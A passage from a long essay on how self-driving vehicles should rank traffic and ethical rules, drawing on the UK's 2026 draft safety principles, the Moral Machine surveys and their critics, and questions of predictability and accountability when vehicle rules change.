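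The government published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). It chose the careful and competent driver as the standard, the minimum the Act allows, and argued that this is already a higher bar than the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk. Under the ten draft principles, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. maintain control at all times
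3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt their driving to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits they were designed for
10. take account of the particular features of the territory where they operate

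Principle 1 covers speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions. It also includes the Highway Code, and therefore rule 129 and its exception for stationary vehicles. Under principle 4, a car should recognise the conditions, adjust its driving and maintain safe margins. This mostly means applying an unchanged rule.

The layers here differ in who may change them. Parliament controls the aims, ministers draft the principles for Parliament to approve, and companies decide how their cars will meet them. The draft does not rank the ten principles, and ministers must have particular regard to all of them. If an ambulance can pass only if a car mounts the kerb, principle 8 may favour doing so, while principle 1 counts against it. Anyone writing a rulebook would have to resolve that conflict before the car went on the road.

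The government left out a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has no large-scale deployments to supply the data, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The government also left explainability, cyber security and software updates to other parts of the regulatory system. With layered rules, a company would use updates to change the lower layers, so the conditions attached to a vehicle's authorisation will have to catch any update that weakens a higher layer.

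The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). ITS UK, the transport technology association, supports the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published its response yet. Lightwood, the responsible minister, told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that it would receive the final statement for approval in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

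### Departing from the rules at sea

Ships have followed a ranking of this kind for much longer. Under the international collision regulations, two power-driven vessels meeting head-on should each turn to starboard. If there are rocks to starboard, Rule 2 allows a vessel to depart from the regulations when necessary to avoid immediate danger, but not to save time. Avoiding disaster therefore ranks above the ordinary steering rules.

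The nearest equivalent for drivers is the defence of necessity. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that a rulebook builds in such exceptions, since a clash between an ethical rule and a lower-ranked traffic rule automatically creates one. Without thresholds, this exception is much wider than the one at sea, because a car could break a traffic rule for any reduction in risk, however slight, whereas a ship's master may depart from the rules only to avoid immediate danger.

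Rule 2 also does not excuse a crew that neglected ordinary precautions. A ranking alone does not guard against such neglect, because it only identifies the best option still available. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that is overtaking a long truck when it reaches a no-overtaking sign, with no room to move back. The car obeyed every rule until it could no longer avoid breaking one. The proposed planner uses ranked traffic rules but also looks further ahead, so that the car returns to its lane in time.

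### Who fixes the ranking

Censi and colleagues think that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate. These priorities can determine which vehicle a car hits. In their simulation, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

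The duty-of-care approach would also keep the car in its lane. But a company that pays for the collisions its cars cause has a financial interest in putting fault above harm, so it should not set that priority alone.

Engineers also disagree about less dramatic priorities. Wongpiromsarn's team ranks a merging car's distance from other vehicles above passenger comfort, while Hajieghrary and colleagues put following distance in the lowest tier, below comfort. Both rankings come from research prototypes, and neither is law. But if one manufacturer adopted each, their passengers and nearby drivers would face different risks, and buyers would be unlikely to know.

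A legislature could not sensibly rank every rule. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen groups, including one against scaring farm animals. They regard only the top priority, human safety, as settled. Legislators could rank the few groups of rules that shift danger between people, set the thresholds for those groups, and leave the other rules to somebody else.

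### Vague words at the top

The fixed layer can still change if people reinterpret its wording. The British draft includes "safe margins" and warns against a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. Participants in government workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous too. Suppose an inspector reads "safe margins" as 150 metres of empty road before a car may pass the lorry, and a year later accepts 120 metres. The inspector has revised the top layer without changing its words, and perhaps without any authority to do so.

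Even precise-sounding wording leaves room for discretion. Chang and colleagues tried two versions of the rule about staying on the correct side of the road, one applied to the car's whole outline and the other only to its centre point. Switching to the centre point changed which trajectory ranked higher under the rulebook in 69 comparisons.

More exact rules can reduce the problem while still letting cars respond to the weather. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns the Highway Code's advice on following distance into a formula that multiplies the car's normal stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If a wet road had a factor of 2 and fog a factor of 1.5, the distance would double, and the fog would add nothing. That may be a mistake, since fog on a wet road is surely more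 dangerous than a wet road alone, but anyone who reads the formula can see the problem and object to it.

Exact formulas cannot cover every emergency, so the rule at sea refers to "immediate danger" instead of listing specific hazards. Routine driving needs less discretion. Britain could keep "safe margins" in its statement, publish the distances that inspectors accept, and require the same approval for changing those distances as for changing the statement's wording.

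## Do differences in values justify different rules?

Suppose British inspectors required 150 metres of empty road before a car could pass the lorry, and inspectors in another country accepted 100. The cyclist coming round the bend would be in more danger in the second country. Someone might defend the difference by arguing that the two publics have different values:

1. People in different places, and at different times, disagree about how vehicles should divide risk.
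2. Public rules should reflect the views of the public that lives under them.
3. Therefore vehicles should follow different rules in different places, and the rules should change when the public's views do.

Reed and colleagues accept something close to this, since each country would set its own goal function and cars would switch functions at the border.

### The Moral Machine

Evidence for the first premise often comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. In each session, visitors saw 13 scenarios in which a driverless car could not avoid killing somebody, and chose which of two groups should die. The groups could differ in species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing the road legally. The car might have to swerve to spare a group. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and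 colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Many features varied at once, so the researchers estimated how much each one changed the probability that users would spare a group, averaged over the others. The difference for age was 49 percentage points, so users spared the younger group about three times in four. The other strong preferences were for humans over pets and for larger groups over smaller ones. Users also tended to favour women, fit people and people of higher status.

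The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had a weaker preference for the young and for people of high status. Both preferences were stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Respondents there also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

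These are mainly differences in how strongly people favoured one group, and they need not lead to different rules. If 60% of people in one country and 80% in another would spare the child, a majority vote in each would give the cars the same instruction. The cars' instructions would differ only if the rule reflected the strength of the preference, as a weight in a goal function might.

The differences are easy to overstate because the project's website rescales each preference so that the weakest of 117 countries scores 0 and the strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores as a benchmark for robots run by language models. The United States scores 0.68 on sparing the larger group, and Japan scores 0.00. Japan's score means only that no other country on the list had a weaker preference, not that people there are indifferent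 to how many people die.

### What the critics found

Awad and colleagues acknowledged that their respondents chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The clusters match known cultural groupings, so the answers are not purely random, but people who visit a website about driverless cars may still differ from others in their country. The dilemmas also assumed that the car could identify everyone and predict the deaths with certainty. Awad and colleagues therefore advised policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

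A more damaging criticism is that users could not say that a feature should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program cars. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women. When others were also allowed to treat both equally, 97.9% did. In a later study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car programmed to use only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also used personal features.

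Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) that only the first two options mentioned killing. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording of the third option, and its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

"Treat them equally" also doesn't specify what the car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) gave 102 people impartial options that did: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular. The answers on age show that results can depend heavily on the question asked.

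| Impartial option | Share choosing it over saving the young or the old |
|---|---|
| Treat both equally (Bigman and Gray) | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray) | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41% |

The studies recruited different people, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But a legislature that wanted its rules on age to reflect public opinion could reach opposite conclusions depending on which of two reasonable surveys it used.

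Other work casts doubt on how deep the cultural differences go. Karl Landsteiner Private University's *Moral dilemma is solved similarly worldwide* (2022) repeated older trolley experiments with more than 27,000 people in over 45 countries and reports that their solutions were similar worldwide. More recent projects have used the Moral Machine as a benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models 10,000 dilemmas and measures how far their preferences are from the worldwide human average. On this measure, a model that ignored social status would score worse than an otherwise identical one that shared the average user's bias. Neither of the 2026 papers tests whether the regional differences would recur in a new sample.

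### Experts and a cyclist

Crash dilemmas are also a poor guide to ordinary driving, where a car constantly chooses between small risks and rarely between two certain deaths. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, studied a case much like that of the lorry. They interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and six from industry. The study starts from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to people's reasons for wanting it to act in a certain way.

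The experts first described what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers drew up 13 categories of reasons from their answers, including safety, legality, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local norms. The experts then watched a video in which a car taking its passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is currently empty.

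Only the expert with a legal background explicitly argued that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should overtake, because following would disrupt traffic, frustrate people or make the cyclist uncomfortable. Others predicted that the passenger would take the wheel and overtake. The experts agreed that safety came first, but one cited it as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre and another as a reason not to hold up traffic. Part of the disagreement was about the law, since one expert assumed that the British exception for slow cyclists applied.

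Suryana and colleagues conclude that a car should always put safety first, obey the law by default, and depart from it for practical reasons only if safety is fully maintained. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle the case they studied, because overtaking without a clear view adds some risk. The study is better evidence of which reasons matter than of how many people hold each view. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, nearly all the experts worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and the researchers mostly asked them what would happen in the video rather than what should happen.

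### Local customs and moral relativism

One of the experts pointed out that Dutch and American cyclists may place the same value on not harming anyone and still behave differently at pedestrian crossings because their customs differ.

A relativist makes the much stronger claim that the right way to divide risk depends on what people in a place believe is right. On this view, if most people in a country think that saving time for a queue of traffic matters more than a cyclist's safety, then in that country it does. Disagreement alone does not establish this. People once disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer, but the answer did not vary from country to country. Relativism also implies that a revised rule could never be better than the old one, only more popular, which is awkward for anyone who wants to improve rules over time. A campaigner who argued that cyclists deserved more protection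 would be wrong by definition until enough people agreed.

One can argue for adapting to local customs without accepting relativism. Suppose every car follows the principle that it should not endanger people who are relying on it to behave normally. In one city, drivers usually stop for a pedestrian waiting at an unmarked crossing, so a pedestrian may step out expecting the car to stop. In another city, drivers never stop at such crossings. If a car braked sharply there, the driver behind might hit it, or the pedestrian might walk into the next lane, where nobody is stopping. The same principle therefore requires cars to drive differently in the two cities, just as it requires them to drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France.

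In the terms used earlier, this is application, not revision, so a defender of fixed principles has no reason to object.

A custom deserves this respect only when the people at risk depend on it. If drivers in a town habitually pass cyclists too closely, a driverless car should expect this but has no reason to copy it, because the cyclists gain nothing from the habit. Another expert in Suryana and colleagues' study made a similar point about places where drivers ignore the rules at roundabouts.

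Some of the Moral Machine's national differences may also come from local conditions. Users from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that these users were accustomed to people breaking rules without punishment. They may also have been more tolerant because, where there are few usable crossings, people often have no legal way to cross. Users in richer and poorer countries might agree that reckless people have a weaker claim to protection, and disagree only about whether jaywalking is reckless.

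### What a majority may demand

Even if a moral disagreement is real, the second premise needs a limit. A town may vote for lower speed limits, and the people who lose the vote have to drive more slowly. But a preference about one's own risks differs from a preference about how much a stranger's life should count. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the latter an external preference, and argued that a government that counts such preferences fails to treat people as equals.

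Social status is the hard case. Moral Machine users favoured high-status characters, such as executives, over homeless people, and the preference was strongest in the Southern cluster. Suppose a government in that cluster proposed to write this preference into law as a local value.

The government would first have to show that people really want this. After their 13 decisions, Moral Machine users could set a slider for how important each feature should be, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Awad and colleagues report the answers of 585,531 users in their reply to Bigman and Gray. The preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. The sliders clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only on status, where users now mostly wanted equal treatment. Paulo and colleagues' participants chose an impartial option 74% of the time when the victims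 were a doctor and a homeless person. Many people apparently have a status bias that they would not want a car to act on.

But if most people in some country did want this, even after careful thought, the second premise would require cars to give a homeless pedestrian less protection. The pedestrian would face extra danger only because other people thought less of them, and would get nothing in return. The preference was also stronger in countries with greater economic inequality, so a rule that followed it would protect poor people least where they were already worst off. A majority has no right to impose such a rule, even if most people want it. Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics is consistent with this view.

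This argument does not necessarily rule out giving priority to children, which is far more popular. Unlike homelessness, youth is a stage that everyone passes through, and most people hope to grow old, so a rule that favours the young could treat people alike over their whole lives. However, people who are already old when the rule begins would face more danger without ever having benefited from it. Reasonable people can disagree about age, but the conflicting survey results are a weak basis for deciding who should be in more danger.

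Another question is whose views count as the public's. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, collected 5,045 judgments of how bad it would be for a car's vision system to mistake one thing for another. These judgments can change what the system reports. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that a shape is empty street and a 40% chance that it is a dog. If missing a dog is twice as bad as a false alarm, calling the shape "street" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and calling it "dog" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the system should report a dog.

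The answers differed significantly between men and women, and between people judging as passengers and people judging as other road users. The differences were large enough to affect how reliably a system would detect pedestrians close to the car. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting any of the results. Setting different rules for each country would not separate passengers from pedestrians, since most people are both in the same week. A government that surveyed only people who ride in driverless cars would learn the views of passengers and might mistake them for the values of the whole country.

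### Who goes first at a junction

Local communities have a better claim to set the rules when the burden is delay and they share it. The transport engineer Miloš Mladenović and the philosopher Tristram McPherson examined such a case in *Engineering Social Justice into Traffic Control for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2016). Conventional traffic lights control whole streams of vehicles. If vehicles can communicate, software could instead give each one its own time to cross, and someone would have to decide which vehicles go first.

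If a car is waiting on a side street while 20 cars approach on the main road, letting it cross now might delay each of them by 3 seconds, or 60 seconds in total. If the next natural gap is 50 seconds away, software that minimises total delay will make the side-street car wait. If the waiting vehicle is instead a bus carrying 30 people, and each car on the main road carries one, software that counts vehicles will still make it wait, but software that counts people will let it go first, because waiting would delay its passengers by 1,500 seconds in total.

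Mladenović and McPherson argue that justice in traffic control requires equal access to the road as well as efficiency. They propose that users choose a priority level for each trip and spend non-monetary credits on it. A parent taking a sick child to hospital could spend credits to get there sooner, then choose a low priority for the next trip to the shops. If people paid in money, a wealthy commuter could buy priority every morning, and the software would end up favouring people of higher status.

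Even if everyone received the same number of credits, a nurse who is often on call might run out while a retired driver had plenty left. Pedestrians would have no vehicle to spend credits on, and they may have no time to cross a junction where software fits cars closely together.

One city could reasonably favour buses, and another could try to keep waiting times equal, because most residents would lose time at some junctions and gain it at others, and they could vote to change the system. This reasoning fails for people on a side street who always lose time, so each city would also need a maximum wait and a guaranteed crossing time for pedestrians.

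### Which disagreements would survive better questions?

The best evidence on ordinary driving suggests that countries disagree less than the Moral Machine implies. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how vehicles should distribute risk in traffic. The answers were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority rejected simply minimising the probability of an accident.

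This weakens the first premise, but people who agree on general principles may still disagree about the details. People in two countries might agree that the severity of a crash matters as well as its probability, but want different lengths of empty road before a car passes a lorry.

To find out, researchers could put the lorry case to representative samples in several countries. They should tell participants how many collisions a small risk per manoeuvre would cause across a fleet, how much time the queue would save and how drivers in their area usually behave. Participants should answer both as someone in the queue and as the cyclist, and be able to say that a personal characteristic should not count. The researchers should also repeat the survey every few years, because Awad and colleagues warned in 2018 that preferences might change once driverless cars had killed people whose names the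 public knew.

If national differences disappeared when everyone had the same information about the road, countries could share one rule and apply it to local conditions. If people in one country still wanted cars to have 100 metres of empty road ahead before passing a lorry, and people in another wanted 150, each country would have a good reason to set its own distance, as long as both distances limited the danger to cyclists.

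## Does adaptation make vehicles unpredictable?

Suppose that from 1 March a country lets driverless cars pass the lorry with 100 metres of empty road ahead instead of 150. A cyclist who rides round that bend every morning has learned that these cars usually wait. On 1 March she meets one in her lane. The new distance may be safe enough on average, but she did not expect the car to be there.

Opponents of adaptive ethics can turn her case into a general objection:

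1. People on the road avoid one another largely by anticipating what others will do.
2. They cannot anticipate a vehicle whose rules keep changing.
3. Therefore changing the rules makes the road more dangerous.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Even Reed and colleagues, who want legislators to keep revising goal functions, accept it. They argue that a car that doesn't stop at a red light when people expect it to may be driving without reasonable consideration for others, which is an offence in Britain. The second premise is weaker, because people at a crossing respond to what a car does, not to its rules. A car can surprise them even if its rules have never changed, and revising them can bring its behaviour closer to what people expect.

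Predictability also means different things to different people. A pedestrian needs to know what a particular car will do in the next three seconds. An engineer needs to know what the software will do in all the traffic and weather it may encounter. A citizen wants to know what rule the cars follow and how much danger it allows. These needs can conflict. If a car stopped abruptly for every bird, an engineer could easily predict its behaviour, but it would surprise the driver behind. If a car had learned to drive like the locals, a pedestrian might find it easy to predict, even if engineers could not write down its rule and citizens could not look it up.

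### Cars that stop where others don't expect it

A set of design principles reported by the World Economic Forum (2019) puts predictable behaviour and obedience to traffic rules in the same item. The two usually go together, but where most drivers roll slowly through a stop sign, a car that obeys the law by stopping completely may surprise the driver behind.

The best-known evidence comes from California, where companies testing automated vehicles had to report every collision, however slight. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reviewed 256 reports from October 2014 to March 2020. Other drivers hit vehicles in autonomous mode from behind 17.2 times per million miles, 4.8 times the rate of 3.6 for human-driven cars. The human rate came from a study that recorded more than 3,500 people driving their own cars, with results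 weighted to match the ages of American drivers.

Location probably explains part of the gap. In business and industrial districts, the human rate was 7.6. Waymo, which tested mostly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, and the two margins of error overlap. Cruise had a rate of 43.6 in downtown San Francisco, but Goodall had no good human baseline for streets that dense.

The difference was clearest when the vehicle had already stopped. Other drivers hit stationary automated vehicles 8.9 times per million miles, against 1.8 for human-driven cars in business districts. For moving vehicles in similar surroundings, the difference was not statistically significant. Goodall inferred that if the vehicles' behaviour contributed, when and where they stopped was a likelier cause than how hard they braked. The reports don't show why the drivers behind failed to stop, and most of the crashes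 did little damage. But if the inference is right, revising the rules about stopping would have been a sensible remedy.

More recent figures are quite different. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024. Over about 50 million miles, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo cars 0.26 times per million miles, against 0.43 for human-driven cars. The Waymo rate is 40% lower, but it is based on only 13 crashes, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no difference. Waymo cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

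This does not show that Goodall was wrong. Teoh and colleagues counted only collisions that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, which excluded 78% of the incidents they assessed. Many of the bumps in the Californian reports would also have been excluded. Their comparison covered only Waymo, because other companies do not publish enough mileage data. Still, the 4.8 figure is not a reliable description of today's driverless cars.

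Studies of crash types can make the older pattern seem current. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 crashes involving automated vehicles. In 32.6% of them, one vehicle ran into the back of another that had stopped, and in another 10.9% the vehicle in front was slowing down. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile. In Teoh and colleagues' counts, two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind make up about 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's share is higher even though its rate of these crashes is lower, because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds.

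*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) also studies shares, so it can include every American operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Automated vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles, so these crashes show no sign that automated vehicles stop more than human drivers do. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, however, automated vehicles were stationary 65% of the time and human-driven vehicles 6%. A car that stops in an unexpected place could produce that pattern, but so could one that stops because it detects another vehicle drifting towards it. Jang also finds no sign that abrupt braking distorts the rear-end results, but this is only limited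 reassurance, because a car hit while braking hard would still be moving.

None of these studies compares a fleet before and after a change in its ethical rules, so they cannot measure the danger to the cyclist on 1 March. They do suggest that a car can obey the law exactly and still be unpredictable to other people.

### What people expect and what they approve of

The question is difficult partly because "expect" has two meanings. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025), most of whose authors work at Waymo, distinguishes what people think will happen from what they think ought to happen. Most people expect some drivers to speed and also think they shouldn't. On a road where everyone does 36 mph in a 30 mph zone, a car doing 30 does what people think it should, but not what they predict.

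Both kinds of expectation vary with local custom and shift over time. The arrival of electric scooters, for instance, changed what drivers look out for. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues would judge driving mainly by what society thinks ought to happen, within the limits of what is feasible, but they also allow for behaviour that improves on present custom. After a minor motorway collision, for example, many people think both drivers should pull on to the hard shoulder, but it may be safer for them to leave at the next exit and stop there. A fleet reprogrammed to do this might prevent some second collisions, but its cars would appear to be fleeing the scene until other drivers knew about the change.

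A driving examiner assumes that a learner who passes has the common sense to handle situations the test did not cover. *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, a 2021 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, argues against assuming this of automated vehicles. It proposes keeping the diagnostic purpose of the trolley dilemmas but changing their premises, and including common sense in tests on the rules of the road. De Freitas and colleagues want driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. These criteria can conflict. A car that drove exactly the same way in every city would be uniform, but that might make it unpredictable in a city with unusual customs.

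Fraade-Blanar and colleagues object to defining good driving by lists of qualities, because people disagree about which qualities matter and the best behaviour depends on the circumstances. This is a fair criticism of such lists as a whole, but researchers can measure predictability by showing people a scene and asking what the car will do next.

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) modified a self-driving car's planning software so that a screen showed which concepts were influencing its decisions. On a private track, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The safety driver thought the area was the reason, but the screen showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, it set off again. Elsewhere the car stopped beside a traffic cone,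 and it stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone. The software had wrongly detected a stopped vehicle ahead.

The professional driver sitting inside the car misread it both times, even though nobody was revising its priorities. Nine drivers and engineers from the developer, Motional, and 30 members of the public then watched replays online. The explanations improved the understanding of eight of the nine and 27 of the 30. People whose understanding improved more also became better at predicting what the car would do if the scene were different.

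On test data, only 23% of the concepts the display flagged were correct, although even a mistaken label could reveal what was influencing the planner. Pedestrians have no such display and must judge what a car will do from its speed and position, so a company that revises a rule should test whether they can still do this.

### Why a small revision can be hard to test

The planner that Kenny and colleagues studied chooses the highest-scoring of several possible paths, much as a car with a goal function would. The scores change gradually as the weights change, but the choice switches abruptly when a different path scores highest. This is why raising the weight on delay from 0.5 to 0.6 was enough to make the car pass the lorry.

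A limit on the size of each revision can make testing easier. Suppose the function has n attributes, each scored from 0 to 1. The lead of option a over option b is:

L = Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))

Each difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so a revision that changes each of the n weights by at most δ can change the lead by at most nδ. With 10 attributes and a limit of 0.01, the lead can change by at most 0.1. The car will therefore still choose any option that led all the others by more than 0.1, and engineers can concentrate on the closer decisions.

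Behaviour can still change abruptly in those closer decisions. Ten revisions at the limit could together move a lead by 1.0, so the limit should apply to the total change since the last full test. The calculation also assumes that everyone else behaves as before. If the car crosses the line instead of waiting, the cyclist brakes and the driver behind may follow the car across, and recordings of earlier traffic cannot show what happens next.

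If the weights also change during a journey, a car that replans ten times a second may start to pull out, pause and start again because the top-ranked option keeps changing. Engineers can reduce this by freezing the weights until the manoeuvre is over, or by letting the car switch only to an option that scores clearly higher than the current one.

The number of combinations is a larger problem. Ten settings with three possible values each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of the rules. Testing each version in 60 combinations of road, weather and light would take about 3.5 million cases. If a published revision contains only one version, testers have 60 cases to cover. A system that can adjust all ten settings itself might end up in any of the 3.5 million. Traffic rules that differ between states, counties and towns add more cases.

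Better simulation can speed up testing. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, published in 2021, mixed ordinary simulated traffic with deliberately difficult manoeuvres by other vehicles. On a simulated motorway, this method measured accident rates several orders of magnitude faster without losing accuracy. But each extra on-off setting doubles the number of combinations to test, so a thousandfold gain covers only about ten more settings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Accident rates also do not show whether a car confused people who managed to get out of its way.

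Delaying the release also lets engineers run the new rule in the background, without letting it control the car, and list the moments when it would have chosen differently. They can then release it to a few vehicles. In the opinion column *Autonomous cars need common sense*, Raichelgauz puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. If 40 of them received a new rule and each drove 200 miles a day, they would cover 240,000 miles in a month. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, other drivers would rear-end them about 0.06 times. Even if the new rule tripled that risk, the month would probably pass without such a crash.

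A small trial can therefore catch obvious faults but not a moderate rise in serious collisions. Engineers would have to look for earlier signs of trouble, such as how often drivers behind the cars brake hard. But they should be careful about turning such a sign into a target. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that if insurers charged more for hard braking, some drivers might hold back even when they needed to brake to avoid a collision. A company could likewise make its software less safe by designing it to improve the measure.

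### Can a citizen find out the rule?

Citizens cannot run simulations, but they can reasonably ask what rule the cars follow. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex keeps rules secret, for example, and changes them so often that his subjects cannot plan around them. Four of the requirements Fuller drew from these failures are especially relevant to vehicles. Rules should be public, apply only to the future and stay reasonably constant, and officials should follow them in practice.

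Fuller was writing about rules that people have to obey, whereas a goal function gives instructions to a machine. The cyclist does not have to obey the goal function, but it determines how much danger other people may put her in, and she may want to know that before deciding whether to ride on that road.

A scheduled public revision can meet the first three requirements fairly easily. The government could publish the new distance in January, bring it into force in March and keep it unchanged for a year. The fourth requirement takes more work, because inspectors would have to compare the vehicles' records with the rule. If the published distance is 150 metres but the cars misjudge it and cross with 130, a citizen who knows the rule still does not know what the cars do.

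An unannounced change by a manufacturer fails the test of publicity, even if the company makes such changes rarely and tests them well.

A deeper problem with runtime adjustment is that a change takes effect before the people it affects can learn about it. Suppose a car gives the cyclist's risk less weight because the people queuing behind are becoming impatient. Publishing the car's records the next day would help an investigator but not her. An inspector would also struggle to check whether the car had followed its rule, because the rule would have changed along with the car's behaviour.

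Even if the government published the rule for making adjustments, as a defender might suggest, that rule alone would not tell the cyclist what to expect when the adjustments depended on preferences the system had collected since publication.

Some runtime adjustment is compatible with Fuller's requirements. Lütge and colleagues suggested adjusting the time a driver gets to take back control, subject to a safe minimum. If that minimum is public and stays the same, drivers can rely on getting at least that much time, even if the system sometimes gives them more.

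Keeping a rule constant can also prolong a danger. If the 100-metre distance proves dangerous in April, the government should not wait until the following March to change it. Fuller asked only for reasonable constancy, which allows an emergency change with immediate public notice.

### Human drivers and whole fleets

Human drivers often change how they drive, for example when they are late, tired or carrying a baby, and they don't announce it beforehand. Bin-Nun, Derler and colleagues observe in *How should autonomous vehicles drive?* that skilled drivers use experience and common sense when objectives conflict, whereas an automated vehicle may rely on principles that people wrote when designing it. A defender of adaptation might argue that if roads can cope with millions of drivers who change their behaviour, they could also cope with vehicles that do so.

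This reply shows that people can anticipate some drivers who do not follow fixed rules. But human drivers mostly vary their driving independently of one another. One is in a hurry while the next is not, so the overall pattern of driving on a road stays much the same from day to day, and people can learn it.

Suppose 1,000 drivers come up behind stopped lorries on a stretch of road each day, and 5% of them pull out where the view is short. A cyclist who rides there each morning will meet different drivers, but about 50 will pull out every day. Now suppose driverless cars that never pull out there replace 200 of those drivers. The number falls to about 40. If an update then makes all 200 cars pull out, the number rises overnight to about 240, a sixfold increase that ordinary variation among human drivers would not produce.

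Uniformity can also help people. Once the cyclist has learned how one of the fleet's cars behaves, she knows how they all behave, which she can't do with human drivers. But a fleet-wide revision makes that knowledge wrong for everyone at once, without changing how the cars look.

Releasing the revision to a few cars at a time is safer from the engineer's point of view, but it may be worse for the cyclist, because identical-looking cars would follow different rules for several weeks. It would be better to change every car in one district on an announced date, watch what happens and then move to the next district. Residents of each district would have to learn only one new pattern.

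Sudden changes can go well when everybody knows about them. In September 1967, after a long publicity campaign, Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. People knew about the change and took extra care, and crashes fell at first. A new weight in a vehicle's goal function would attract much less attention, and some of the people it affects, such as young children and tourists, would never hear about it.

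Giving notice of the new rule is therefore not enough. Before the 100-metre distance takes effect, the government should require tests in which the oncoming cyclist still expects the car to wait. If the manoeuvre is safe only when the cyclist knows about the new rule and slows down for the bend, the cars should keep to 150 metres.

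## Who answers for a decision after the rules have changed?

Good testing will not prevent every crash. Suppose the 100-metre distance takes effect on 1 March, and two days later the cyclist comes round the bend and runs into a driverless car that is passing the lorry. She will want an explanation, she may want somebody to take the blame, and she will need somebody to pay for her treatment. These can come from different people. An insurer that did nothing wrong can pay, and an engineer who was not at fault can explain the car's decision.

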